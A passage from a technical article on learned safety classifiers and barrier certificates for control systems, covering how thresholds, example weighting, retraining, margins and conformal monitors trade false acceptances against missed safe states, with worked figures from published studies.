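Training on points is the better choice while an attack still finds real failures, because evaluating a network at a point takes far less computation than bounding it over a box. Region training becomes worthwhile when the attack finds almost no failures but the verifier leaves many boxes undecided or takes hours to finish. It can also help when fixing some points keeps breaking others, since its loss covers all the states between them. It cannot help if the network is too small to satisfy the property.

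The six-dimensional quadrotor ended with 29 million boxes, each described by 12 numbers, which would take about 1.4 gigabytes in 32-bit form, so memory was not the main obstacle in these experiments. But training had started with 46,336 boxes, and the growth gets worse with dimension. Splitting one side at a time delays this growth but does not remove it. Shi and colleagues tested nothing above eight dimensions, and they suggest splitting on the network's internal activations for larger systems.

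Training can stop before the region loss reaches zero. On the six-dimensional quadrotor, CT-BaB stopped with 4.4% of its boxes unproved, and the verifier finished the proof in under a minute. If an attack finds no failures in the remaining boxes, running a stronger verifier may take less time than further training and cannot make the network reject more safe states.

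## Choosing how far to trade one error for the other

Whatever retraining method engineers use, they have to decide how cautious the classifier should be. In this section, a high output means danger, and the classifier rejects a state when its output reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes false acceptances but adds missed safe states, and training on more unsafe examples tends to have the same effect. How far to go in this direction depends on how much harm each type of error does.

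### The cost rule

Suppose a false acceptance costs A, a missed safe state costs B, and correct verdicts cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a state is unsafe. Accepting the state has an expected cost of pA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Rejecting is at least as good when

pA ≥ (1 − p)B, or equivalently p ≥ B / (A + B)

If a false acceptance is 50 times as harmful as a missed safe state, the network should reject any state whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/51, or about 2%. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally harmful, which would mean a crash is no worse than a needless stop.

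A pendulum under a fixed controller involves no chance, so each state is either safe or unsafe, and p is the share of unsafe states among all those that get the same output. The rule works if the network is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 2% of the states with an output of 0.02 are unsafe. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* notes that the true probabilities are rarely known in cost-sensitive learning, but that shifting the threshold by the calculated amount is a common heuristic anyway. A more reliable method is to try many thresholds on labelled states kept out of training and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

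Calibration also means that, among states with an output near θ, there are (1 − θ)/θ safe states for every unsafe one. Each false acceptance removed therefore adds one missed safe state when the threshold is near 0.5, nine near 0.1, and 49 near 0.02.

### Repeating unsafe examples

Engineers can also account for the costs of errors by changing the balance of the training set. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan proved how to choose that balance so that an ordinary classifier makes the best decisions for given costs.

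Take 100 similar training states, of which 10 are unsafe and 90 are safe. A network that cannot tell them apart should output 0.1 for all of them. If each unsafe example appears nine times, there are 90 of each kind and the output rises to 0.5. In general, using k copies of every unsafe example multiplies the odds by k:

p′ / (1 − p′) = k · p / (1 − p)

The new output p′ reaches 0.5 when the right-hand side equals 1, at p = 1/(1 + k). With k = 9, a threshold of 0.5 on p′ acts like a threshold of 0.1 on p. To match the cost rule, k must equal A/B, so a cost ratio of 50 requires 50 copies of each unsafe example. Weighting each unsafe example by 50 in the loss instead has the same effect.

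Engineers can easily count the costs twice by accident. If they use 50 copies and also lower the threshold to 1/51, the network behaves as if a false acceptance were 2,500 times as harmful as a missed safe state. Balanced training sets can have a similar effect. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) drew pendulum states uniformly and found that 12.5% were unsafe. A training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states multiplies the odds that a state is unsafe by seven, so a threshold of 0.5 already has the same effect as a threshold of 0.125 without balancing.

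The derivation assumes that every unsafe example gets the same number of copies. Retraining on counterexamples breaks this assumption, because all the new examples come from places where the network fails. Suppose a search adds 200 unsafe states to a strip that had 10 unsafe and 90 safe ones. The new points help if the network can learn to separate the two kinds. Otherwise, its output in the strip rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and it rejects all 90 safe states. The effective k is 21 in the strip and 1 everywhere else, and it depends on how many points the search returned, not on how much harm either error does.

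The other assumption is that the network's output follows the new odds. Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners. His argument does not cover neural networks, but it is a reason to measure the effect of a given weight.

### Six systems and a genetic algorithm

Phan and colleagues tested neural state classification on six systems with 2 to 29 variables. The table gives both errors, as shares of 10,000 test states, for their main network after training on 20,000 uniformly drawn states.

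| System | A state is unsafe if, within the time limit, | False acceptances | Missed safe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | the voltage can fall below its resting range | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Pendulum | the rod can lean more than 45 degrees | 0% | 0.02% |
| Quadcopter | it can hit the ground | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Cruise control | the car can fall 1 m/s below its set speed | 0.01% | 0.04% |
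| Powertrain | the air-fuel ratio can be over 50% off target | 1.28% | 2.04% |
| Helicopter | it can hit the ground | 0.84% | 0.67% |

Four of the networks make very few mistakes, but the powertrain and the helicopter are much harder to learn because the powertrain's motion is strongly nonlinear and the helicopter has 29 variables.

To find more false acceptances, Phan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate states, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. The score it tries to minimise is

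o(s) = 1 / (8 · (F(s) − b(s))²)

where F(s) is the network's output and b(s) is the oracle's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. An unsafe state with an output of 0.2 scores 1/(8 × 0.64) = 0.20, while a safe state with the same output scores 1/(8 × 0.04) = 3.1. With a threshold of 0.5, every mistake scores at most 0.5 and every correct verdict scores at least 0.5, so the search moves towards confident mistakes. The score includes the true label, which means that the oracle has to label every candidate. That is affordable with a fast simulator but could take very long with a model checker.

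The search returns many failures at once because mistakes lie all along the network's decision boundary. Phan and colleagues retrain only on the false acceptances, including those with poor scores, and repeat this until the search finds none.

### Does the retraining have to converge?

Phan and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, this loop converges to a network with no false acceptances. They assume that after every round the network rejects all the unsafe states in its training set, that missed safe states are no more common in the training set than among new states, and that the falsifier always finds a false acceptance if there is one.

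The proof relies on a bound from statistical learning theory. With probability at least 1 − η,

test error ≤ training error + √( (D · (ln(2m/D) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / m )

where m is the number of training examples and D, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern of labels the network can fit. Each error rate is the sum of false acceptances and missed safe states. Under the assumptions, the missed safe states cancel and the training set contains no false acceptances. The rate of false acceptances on new states is then at most the square root, which tends to zero as retraining adds examples.

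However, the bound holds for training examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the test states. The falsifier chooses points where the current network fails, so each batch depends on the previous rounds and clusters near the boundary. A million examples from one stretch of the boundary would make the square root small without giving any information about the rest of the state space. The proof therefore does not hold as it stands.

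Even for independent examples, the bound is too loose to explain the low error rates. The main network has 261 weights and biases when the system has two variables. If D is also 261 (the true value may be higher) and η is 0.01, the square root is still 5.1% with a million examples. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about five billion examples. Phan and colleagues describe such bounds as very conservative and of little use in practice.

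A false-acceptance rate that tends to zero can also leave a small region of false acceptances after any number of rounds. If the falsifier never missed one, as assumed, a search that found none would prove that none remained. But such a falsifier would be a complete verifier, and a genetic algorithm can miss false acceptances.

The theorem also doesn't limit how many safe states the network rejects. A network that rejects every state satisfies the assumptions about training, because it rejects all the unsafe examples and each round only reduces the share of safe states in the training set. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may be hard to guarantee, and they study the loop's behavior experimentally.

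### What retraining cost in safe states

They retrained networks for four of the systems. They started from networks trained on 20,000 states for the spiking neuron and the quadcopter, and on a million states for the helicopter and the powertrain.

The falsifier initially found hundreds or thousands of false acceptances on the neuron, the quadcopter and the helicopter, but none after 5 to 10 rounds of retraining. The measured false acceptance rate on 10,000 test states also fell to zero, though the true rate could still be around 0.05%. Phan and colleagues report that missed safe states rose only slightly, and they show the increase in a graph.

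The powertrain was different. The falsifier kept finding about 70 false acceptances per round, and after 150 rounds the errors per 10,000 test states were as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 33 | 15 | −18 |
| Missed safe states | 48 | 289 | +241 |

Retraining added about 13 missed safe states for each false acceptance it removed. Whether that was a good trade depends on how harmful each error is. If a false acceptance is 50 times as harmful as a missed safe state, the total harm falls from 33 × 50 + 48 = 1,698 to 15 × 50 + 289 = 1,039. If it is only ten times as harmful, the total rises from 378 to 439, and the engineers should not have retrained the network.

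The ratio is only a rough estimate because it rests on a drop of 18 test states in a single training run. If the two counts came from separate test sets, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 8 to 1 to 55 to 1. The ratio is also an average over 150 rounds, and it may have been much better in the early rounds than in the later ones. The published graph leaves out the powertrain's missed safe states, so readers cannot tell when it would have been best to stop.

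Phan and colleagues do not explain why failures persisted on the powertrain. One possibility is that the network is too small to represent the true boundary, so each repair causes new errors elsewhere. The steady count of about 70 failures per round fits this explanation, but it also fits a learning rate that is too low. Repeating the experiment with a larger network would help distinguish the two explanations.

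All these rates count every part of the state space equally, but a machine in use visits some states far more often than others. Phan and colleagues also tested networks on realistic states, which the simulated systems reach from their normal starting points. A powertrain network trained on a mix of uniform and realistic states classified all 10,000 realistic test states correctly, while the network trained only on uniform states was 96.68% accurate on uniform test states. For cruise control, accuracy was lower on realistic states (99.14%) than on uniform ones (99.95%). When engineers apply the cost rule, they should therefore count errors on the states they expect the machine to visit, and on rare states that a disturbance can push it into.

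### Lowering the threshold

Changing the threshold takes no training. Phan and colleagues tried it on the same four systems and reported false acceptances and overall accuracy, so we can calculate how many more safe states the network missed. On the powertrain, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.34 reduced false acceptances from 0.33% to 0.21% but also lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Per 10,000 states, that is 12 fewer false acceptances but 10 more errors overall, so the network missed 22 more safe states.

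The table gives this calculation for each step, per 10,000 states. The last column is the exchange rate (1 − θ)/θ that a calibrated network would have between the two thresholds.

| System | Change of threshold | False acceptances removed | Safe states lost | Lost per removal | If calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 0.5 to 0.32 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Spiking neuron | 0.32 to 0.06 | 5 | 40 | 8 | 2.1 to 15.7 |
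| Quadcopter | 0.5 to 0.28 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Quadcopter | 0.28 to 0.16 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 2.6 to 5.3 |
| Helicopter | 0.5 to 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Powertrain | 0.5 to 0.34 | 12 | 22 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 1.9 |

Four of the six steps fall within the predicted range, and the other two each involve a single false acceptance. The networks may therefore be fairly well calibrated, but the counts are too small to be sure. On both systems with two steps, the second step added many more missed safe states per false acceptance removed than the first. The lower thresholds eliminated all remaining false acceptances in the test sets for the neuron and the quadcopter.

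On the powertrain, lowering the threshold lost about 2 safe states for each false acceptance removed, and retraining lost about 13. But lowering the threshold left 21 false acceptances while retraining left 15, and removing the last few usually loses the most safe states, so these figures don't show that lowering the threshold is the better method. A fair comparison would lower the threshold further, until only 15 false acceptances were left. Lowering the threshold would be the better method if removing those last six lost fewer than 219 safe states, or about 36 each. In a calibrated network, the number of safe states lost per false acceptance removed does not get that high until the threshold is below 0.03. Phan and colleagues do not give the numbers needed to check this.

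One advantage of retraining is that it can change the order in which the network ranks states, whereas a threshold applies to the whole state space and leaves that order unchanged. Suppose a small pocket of unsafe states has an output of 0.01. To reject the pocket, engineers would have to lower the threshold to 0.01, which would also reject every safe state with a higher output. Retraining can raise the output in the pocket and leave other outputs mostly unchanged. The falsifier suits this purpose because it searches for such confident mistakes.

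### Moving the threshold of a certificate

Engineers can make a certificate stricter in a similar way, by accepting a state only if V(x) ≤ −0.02 instead of V(x) ≤ 0. This is unnecessary after a successful proof, since every accepted state is already safe. Before a proof, it excludes states near the edge, where most violations lie. But the new region must also be forward invariant, and the old region's invariance does not guarantee this. A state with V = −0.03 could move to one with V = −0.01, which is inside the old region but outside the new one.

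Certificates whose value falls at every step do not have this problem, because each smaller region is invariant too. For their Furuta pendulum, Nesti and colleagues suggest shrinking the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1 to xᵀPx < Θ, with Θ between 0 and 1, if tests reveal a false acceptance. They saw no need to shrink it after their search, which varied the model's parameters by 5%.

Shrinking the region would have greatly reduced its volume, which for an ellipsoid in n dimensions is proportional to Θ raised to the power n/2. With the pendulum's four dimensions, Θ = 0.9 keeps 81% of the region and Θ = 0.5 keeps 25%. The same Θ removes a larger share in systems with more variables.

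### Retraining without a falsifier

In the 2017 study, Phan and colleagues did not yet have a falsifier. In each round they drew 10,000 new random states, let the network classify them, and retrained it on the false acceptances. For the spiking neuron, this produced only 31 extra examples over nine rounds. Retraining on them reduced false acceptances from 13 to 0 on another fresh set of 10,000 states, but raised missed safe states from 9 to 71, about 5 more for each false acceptance removed.

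On the pendulum, retraining increased the number of missed safe states without reducing the measured rate of false acceptances, which was already zero. The original network had no false acceptances on its test set or on six of the ten new sets, and retraining used the few found in the other four. Lowering the threshold did not help either, since the rate of false acceptances was the same at every threshold from 0.02 to 0.5.

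The study also describes a way to choose the threshold without knowing A and B, which is to set a limit on the loss of accuracy and then minimise false acceptances. These are the results for two systems, as shares of all test states:

| System | Threshold of 0.5 | Accuracy loss up to 0.1 points | Accuracy loss up to 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Spiking neuron | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

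For the neuron, retraining lowered accuracy by 0.49 points and removed all 13 false acceptances from its test set, while the threshold change lowered accuracy by up to 0.5 points and removed eight of nine from a different test set. These results are too similar to favour either method.

Phan and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same 10,000 states they used to report the results. This tends to make the chosen threshold look slightly better than it is, especially when the choice depends on a handful of states. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of states avoids the problem.

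### When a weight of five was too much

*Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) changed the weights instead of the threshold. Its classifier was a support vector machine, a model that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the examples on either side. The classifier predicted whether an adaptive controller would keep a simulated system within one unit of its target path for 40 seconds, given possible values of two unknown properties of the system.

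They started with 50 random simulations and added 20 batches of 10. Each batch came from places where the classifier's output was close to zero, its boundary between safe and unsafe, with a rule to spread the points out. They then changed the penalty for accepting an unsafe case from equal to the other penalty to five times as high:

| Share of all cases | Equal penalties | Five times the penalty |
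|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 1.30% | 0% |
| Missed safe cases | 1.28% | 9.50% |
| Total error | 2.58% | 9.50% |

On a smaller validation set, false acceptances fell from 2.80% to 0 and total error rose from 4.44% to 9.60%.

The first set of figures implies that the weighted classifier misses 6.3 more safe cases for each false acceptance it removes, which is higher than the penalty ratio of 5. If a false acceptance is five times as harmful as a missed safe case, the original classifier's errors add up to 5 × 1.30 + 1.28 = 7.78 units of harm per 100 cases, and the weighted classifier's add up to 9.50. The weighted classifier is therefore worse when judged by the ratio used to train it. This comparison treats the penalty ratio as a ratio of harms, which is only approximately right, because a support vector machine does not output probabilities and its penalty depends on how far each example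 lies on the wrong side of a margin as well as on whether the verdict is wrong. Quindlen and colleagues also show a classifier with a ratio of 2, but they give error rates only for the original classifier and the one with a ratio of 5, so it is unclear whether a smaller weight would have been enough.

They advise using unequal weights only after the search for new examples is over. The search takes place near the current boundary, so making that boundary deliberately cautious would move the search away from the true one. The same advice makes sense for retraining loops with neural networks, at least when the aim is to locate the true boundary.

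### Moving along the curve or improving it

For a fixed network, each threshold gives one pair of error rates, and these pairs form a curve. Lowering the threshold moves the network along this curve, reducing one error and increasing the other. More data, a larger network or better training can shift the whole curve so that both errors fall.

The clearest example comes from the experiments on the two hardest systems, where Phan and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to a million uniformly drawn states:

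| System | False acceptances | Missed safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Powertrain | 1.28% → 0.33% | 2.04% → 0.42% |
| Helicopter | 0.84% → 0.04% | 0.67% → 0.04% |

The final figures for missed safe states are calculated from the reported accuracy. (The retraining experiment gives 0.48% for the powertrain instead of 0.42%.) Extra data cut both errors by about three quarters or more. Per 10,000 powertrain states, it removed 95 false acceptances and recovered about 160 safe states. The next 150 rounds of retraining removed 18 more false acceptances but lost 241 safe states. The retrained network's total error was 3.04%, nearly as high as the 3.32% of the network trained on only 20,000 states, although far fewer of its errors were false acceptances.

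This improvement required 980,000 additional calls to the oracle. That is a reasonable first step with a fast simulator, but if each label takes a minute, the labeling would take nearly two years on one processor. On the other four systems, larger training sets made no significant difference, probably because so few errors were left to remove.

Choosing the data carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. In a harder test with four unknown quantities and 500 simulations in total, Quindlen and colleagues got an average error of 5.17% with points chosen near the estimated boundary, compared with 9.16% with random points. They do not split these figures into the two kinds of error, but a drop this large at the same penalty suggests a better trade-off curve between them.

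Engineers can judge the effect of retraining by comparing the old and new networks at the same rate of false acceptances. For the powertrain, they would lower the old network's threshold until it also accepted 15 unsafe states per 10,000, then count its missed safe states. If it missed more than 289, retraining improved the trade-off at that rate. If it missed fewer, lowering the threshold worked better than 150 rounds of retraining. This test needs only the outputs and labels of the existing test states, so it takes almost no computation and would be worth running before every decision to continue retraining.

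### Recent measurements of both errors

Few recent measurements cover both errors. Papers on certificates often report only the size of the accepted region or the true feasible rate. Two papers from 2026 report both errors, but they compare methods and do not show how much retraining increases one error for a given reduction in the other.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) compares accepted regions with a known set of safe states. In its running example, classical methods generally struggled, while learned methods recovered regions that were somewhat too small. Using the learned methods to correct a controller's actions still gave high safety rates and good progress along the course, so the missed safe states did not prevent the system from doing its task in that example.

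*VertexCBF* (2026) compares ways of producing training data for neural barrier functions. Data from a search over the full range of control inputs often reduced false acceptances, but tended to make the accepted region too small or the method ineffective. Searching only the vertices, the corner points of that range, generally kept false acceptance rates low and gave the largest region of confirmed safe states, or tied for the largest. This seems to improve the trade-off curve between the two errors by changing the data rather than the penalty.

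Its error rates have different denominators from those used so far. The "false-safe rate" is the share of accepted states that are unsafe, and the "false-unsafe rate" is the share of rejected states that are safe. In the invented example from the first section, the network accepts 9,330 states, of which 20 are unsafe, and rejects 670, of which 490 are safe. Its false-safe rate is 0.2% and its false-unsafe rate is 73%, although it misses only 5% of the safe states.

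The false-safe rate is also undefined when a network rejects everything. *VertexCBF* leaves such training runs out of the average false-safe rate and counts them as zero in the average size of the safe region. A method that often produces such networks can therefore still show a low false-safe rate, and the problem shows up only in the average size of the region.

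## Limiting the number of safe states lost

The easiest way for a network to pass verification is to accept no states as safe. A certificate network that outputs V(x) = 1 for every state satisfies both conditions, and a classifier that labels every state unsafe has no false acceptances for a falsifier to find.

A loss that penalizes only violations is zero for both the empty region and a perfect certificate, so training with that loss does not favor the perfect certificate.

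Every conservative procedure therefore needs a measure of region size as well as a safety condition. The measure can be part of the loss, as in CT-BaB, which adds a penalty when the network accepts too few random states. Engineers can also use it as a stopping rule by setting aside 1,000 confirmed safe states that never enter training and measuring the share the network accepts after each round. This check takes almost no computation, and the share's standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. If the share drops from 90% to 70% in one round, engineers can return to the previous network and change the loss.

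The share of safe states a method misses depends on both how much of the state space is safe and how much the method accepts. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025, a different paper from the 2026 one by Feng, Sahin and colleagues) reports accepted regions as a share of the whole state space. For a drone that has to stay between the ground and a ceiling, its method accepts only 24.6% of the space, but just 26.2% is truly safe, so the accepted region contains about 94% of the safe states. For a 13-dimensional quadrotor that has to avoid a pillar, an older method accepts 71.3% of the space. The paper's own network accepts 93.7%, nearly all of it safe, so the older method misses at least 24% of the safe states.

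### What a margin costs

A margin m means that the network accepts a state only if V(x) ≤ −m. Let s be the slope of V at the boundary, the amount by which V falls per unit of distance moved inwards. At a distance d inside the old boundary, V is about −s · d. This reaches −m at

d = m / s

so the boundary retreats by about m/s. A margin of 0.05 and a slope of 1 give a retreat of 0.05.

How much of the region this removes depends on the number of dimensions. The volume of a ball of radius r in n dimensions is proportional to rⁿ, so the share that remains is

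((r − d) / r)ⁿ = (1 − d/r)ⁿ

For a radius of 1 and a retreat of 0.05, this is 0.95ⁿ:

| Dimensions | Share of the region kept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 12 | 54% |
| 29 | 23% |

The last row has as many dimensions as the helicopter model of Phan and colleagues. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a margin that removes little of the region for a pendulum can remove most of it for a larger system.

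The model assumes a constant slope, but the boundary retreats much further where V is nearly flat. With a slope of 0.1, the estimated retreat is 0.5, and a six-dimensional ball keeps only 1.6% of its volume. If V never falls below −0.04, a margin of 0.05 removes the whole region.

The slope also depends on how V is scaled. V and 10V accept the same states, but 10V is ten times as steep, so the same margin moves its boundary a tenth as far. A margin of 0.05 therefore gives little indication of how far the boundary moves unless we know the slope. During training, a network can also satisfy a margin by becoming steeper near the boundary instead of accepting fewer states.

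When the boundary moves inward by a given distance, a ball loses less volume than any other shape of the same size, and real safe regions are not balls. If a region is only 0.1 thick in one direction, moving the boundary inward by 0.05 on both sides removes all of it. However, the boundary does not move where the region ends at the edge of the state space, for example where every speed in the permitted range is safe.

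Finally, some states in the lost strip may be unsafe. If the old boundary was 0.02 too far out, the first 0.02 of the retreat removes only false acceptances. A machine that stays near its resting point may also seldom visit the outer part of the region.

### Using a margin only where it is needed

A uniform margin has to be large enough for the worst error anywhere on the boundary. Suppose a six-dimensional ball needs a retreat of 0.2 over 5% of its surface and only 0.02 over the rest. A uniform retreat of 0.2 keeps 0.8⁶ = 26% of the region. Local retreats keep

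0.95 × 0.98⁶ + 0.05 × 0.8⁶ = 85%

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) record the states in which a robot collides during training, search the neighbourhood of each one for regions where the network steering the robot chooses unsafe actions, and remove only those regions from the safe set. While the robot is moving, a safety layer makes the smallest change to its speed and turning rate that satisfies a barrier condition. They accept that the search may mark some safe areas as unsafe, because marking unsafe areas as safe would compromise safety.

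On a real wheeled robot, the safety layer raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100% and cut the collision rate from 24.9% to zero, averaged over ten runs. The study does not compare local removal with a uniform margin, so these results do not show how many safe states the local approach saved. The guarantee is also weaker than a proof of forward invariance. Removing an unsafe region leaves in the set the states from which the robot can no longer avoid entering that region. The argument that the remaining set is valid relies on the set being closed and bounded, which does not rule out such states.

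Training on confirmed safe states near the boundary limits the retreat more directly. If a safe state lies 0.01 inside the true boundary and the network has to accept it with the full margin, the learned boundary cannot retreat past that state, so the network has to become steeper there. This may make verification harder, because bounds over a box of the same size are usually looser for a steeper function.

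### Larger networks, tighter bounds and better controllers

A network may miss safe states because it is too small to follow the true boundary. Clement and colleagues doubled the width of their pendulum certificate from 32 to 64 neurons per layer. With enumeration and their usual verifier, the share of missed safe states fell from 2.7% to 2.1%. With gradient search, it rose from 3.1% to 3.2%, which is within the spread between runs. The pendulum leaves little room for improvement, and they did not repeat the test on Cart Pole, where their certificates miss more than half of the safe states.

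A tighter verifier reduces the margin that a proof needs. In the two-neuron ReLU example, the interval bound on the right half exceeds the true maximum by the width of the box, so the true maximum must be at least that far below the limit for the proof to succeed. If a six-dimensional ball of radius 1 with a slope of 1 needed the same margins, boxes of width 0.25 would leave 18% of its volume and boxes of width 0.125 would leave 45%. Halving every side takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many boxes, so using a method with tighter bounds, such as linear bound propagation, is often better than splitting further.

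Switching to α,β-CROWN changed the share of safe states missed by Clement and colleagues' smaller pendulum certificate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Both verifiers can decide networks of this size, so there was probably no looseness left to remove.

In Clement and colleagues' work, which states are truly safe depends on a fixed backup controller. A more capable controller would make some unsafe states safe, and a retrained network could then accept them.

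Feng and colleagues compared controllers on a simulated racing car at high speed. Their learned safety controller kept the car on the track from 76.9% of starting states, compared with 69.4% for a controller that searches for a good sequence of actions at every step. The learned controller was also faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per decision instead of 39. After changing the controller, engineers have to label, retrain and verify again.

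A better controller can lower the true feasible rate. Suppose the old controller keeps 5,000 of 10,000 states safe and the network accepts 4,500 of them, a rate of 90%. A new controller keeps 7,000 safe and the retrained network accepts 5,600 of them, a rate of 80%, but the machine can now use 1,100 more states. When the controller changes, engineers should compare the number of accepted safe states as well as the rate.

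### Withholding the verdict

A monitor does not have to call every state safe or unsafe. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, in *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, add a third answer to the classifiers of Phan and colleagues, so that the monitor can withhold its verdict when a prediction looks unreliable. They use conformal prediction, which compares a new prediction with those on a calibration set of labelled states kept out of training:

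1. Give each calibration state a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true label. A confident, correct prediction scores close to 0.
2. For a new state, compute the score that it would have under each of the two labels.
3. For each label, find the share of calibration states with a higher score. A tiny share means that the state would be unusual if it had that label.
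4. The share for the predicted label is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is 1 minus the share for the other label. Withhold the verdict if either is below a threshold.

Suppose the network gives a state a 30% probability of being unsafe. The state's score is 0.3 if it is safe and 0.7 if it is unsafe. If 60 of 6,000 calibration states score above 0.3 and 12 score above 0.7, the credibility is 1% and the confidence is 99.8%. Although the confidence is high, the low credibility shows that the network was seldom this uncertain on the calibration set.

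Bortolussi and colleagues set the thresholds by training simple classifiers to separate the network's mistakes on the calibration set from its correct predictions. The complete check takes 0.3 to 2 milliseconds, so it can run while the machine operates.

The states on which the monitor withholds its verdict are also useful for retraining. Bortolussi and colleagues apply the rule to a pool of random states, typically 100,000, and have the oracle label only those that get no verdict. They add these states to the calibration set to refine the rule. They then apply the refined rule to a second pool, typically of 200,000 states, and divide the newly labelled states between the training and calibration sets.

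The table shows the results of one round, per 10,000 test states and averaged over five runs. The error counts cover all of the network's predictions, including those the monitor withholds.

| System | Verdicts withheld | False acceptances | Missed safe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 568 → 116 | 17.2 → 5.4 | 24.6 → 2.8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 623 → 102 | 20.6 → 4.6 | 30.6 → 6.2 |
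| Helicopter | 988 → 274 | 33.2 → 11.6 | 48.8 → 11.2 |
| Water tanks | 597 → 70 | 9.6 → 1.0 | 8.6 → 2.8 |
| Cruise control | 346 → 51 | 7.0 → 1.8 | 8.2 → 2.0 |

Both errors fell on all five systems, which did not happen when Phan and colleagues retrained their powertrain network on false acceptances alone. This is probably because uncertain states lie on both sides of the boundary, so the new data include both safe and unsafe states. The powertrain is not one of the five systems, so it is unclear whether the method would also work there.

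Choosing the states mattered more than adding data. For the neuron, adding the chosen states left 116 withheld verdicts and about 8 network errors, while adding the same number of random states left 391 withheld verdicts and 29 errors. On cruise control, adding random states increased withheld verdicts from 346 to 515.

Across the five systems, the monitor withheld about 206 of 208 wrong verdicts before retraining and 48 of 49 afterwards. But it also withheld many correct verdicts, about 13 for each mistake on the neuron, both before and after retraining.

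Withholding a verdict helps only if the machine can respond usefully, such as by slowing down while a slower oracle checks the state. If the machine treats every state without a verdict as unsafe, it loses all the safe states among them. On the neuron before retraining, it could have lost up to 551 safe states this way, compared with the 25 that the network itself missed. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest retraining first to reduce both errors, then loosening the rule for missed safe states so that the monitor withholds fewer verdicts.

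### Correcting a learned value function

Conformal methods can also correct a network without retraining it. Feng and colleagues train a value function V that is positive at safe states, and accept a state x only if V(x) > δ. They choose the correction δ from simulated samples so that, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the accepted states is unsafe. They set ε to 0.001 and β to 10⁻¹⁶.

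The guarantee is probabilistic and allows up to one accepted state in 1,000 to be unsafe. Those unsafe states may all lie in a region that the machine visits often. In the simplest case, where every sampled state is safe, a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 36,800 samples, because 0.999^36,800 is roughly 10⁻¹⁶. The guarantee also assumes that the model of the system is right, and Feng and colleagues do not account for disturbances.

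In return, the method works on systems too large for most exact verifiers, such as the 13-dimensional quadrotor. The number of safe states lost depends on the network's accuracy. Since δ is a uniform margin, a few confident mistakes can raise it for every state. On the quadrotor, a network trained only on about 10 million approximate values had a mean squared error of 0.41, and its safe region was empty after the correction. Feng and colleagues' network, which was also trained on the equations that the true value function satisfies, had an error of 0.009 and kept about 94% of the safe states.

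More training data can have a similar effect. For the racing car, the region was empty after correction when the data came from 150,000 starting states. With 210,000 starting states it filled 53.4% of the state space, and with 300,000 it filled 76.3%. Larger sets brought no further gain.

Penalizing false acceptances can also enlarge the accepted region. In a final stage of training, Feng and colleagues multiply the loss on each false acceptance by 100 · V(x), which puts the most weight on confident mistakes. If V falls at those few states, δ can be smaller, and the network regains safe states all along the boundary. With this stage, the accepted region for the racing car was 76.1% of the state space, up from 66.5% without it. The gain for the drone and the quadrotor was at most half a percentage point. The stage also adds 10,000 training steps, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

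### Keeping the part that can be proved

When a certificate fails verification, part of its accepted region may still be forward invariant. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, search for such a part without changing the network. Their barrier function B accepts a state when B(x) ≤ 0, and the search has two steps:

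1. Divide the permitted states into boxes and compute linear bounds on B at the next state. Keep the boxes whose successors B provably accepts, and split the others until they reach a minimum size.
2. Starting from one accepted state, follow the network's linear regions to trace the connected piece of the accepted region around it. The piece passes if it lies entirely inside the boxes kept in the first step.

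Because the system moves in discrete steps, it could jump from the chosen piece to a separate accepted piece that has not passed the other checks. Vaisi and colleagues therefore also bound how far the system can move in one step and verify that B is positive everywhere outside the piece but within that distance of it.

The method is sound, but it may return nothing. It keeps or discards each connected piece as a whole, so a single undecided box disqualifies the whole piece. The method is therefore most useful when the accepted region has several pieces and only some are faulty. If the region is one piece, as it often is for a pendulum, the method cannot remove a faulty part and keep the rest.

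Vaisi and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum certificate with 20 neurons and a three-dimensional bicycle certificate with 10. The two steps took about 9 seconds in total for the pendulum and 18 for the bicycle. Every box passed the first step in both cases, so the experiments do not show how much of a certificate with real failures the method can save. They also do not report the share of safe states kept.

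The network can have only one hidden layer, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, doubling the network from 32 to 64 neurons made the second step about four times slower. The proofs apply to a neural network that approximates the system's motion, so an error in that approximation could invalidate them.

### What missed safe states cost in operation

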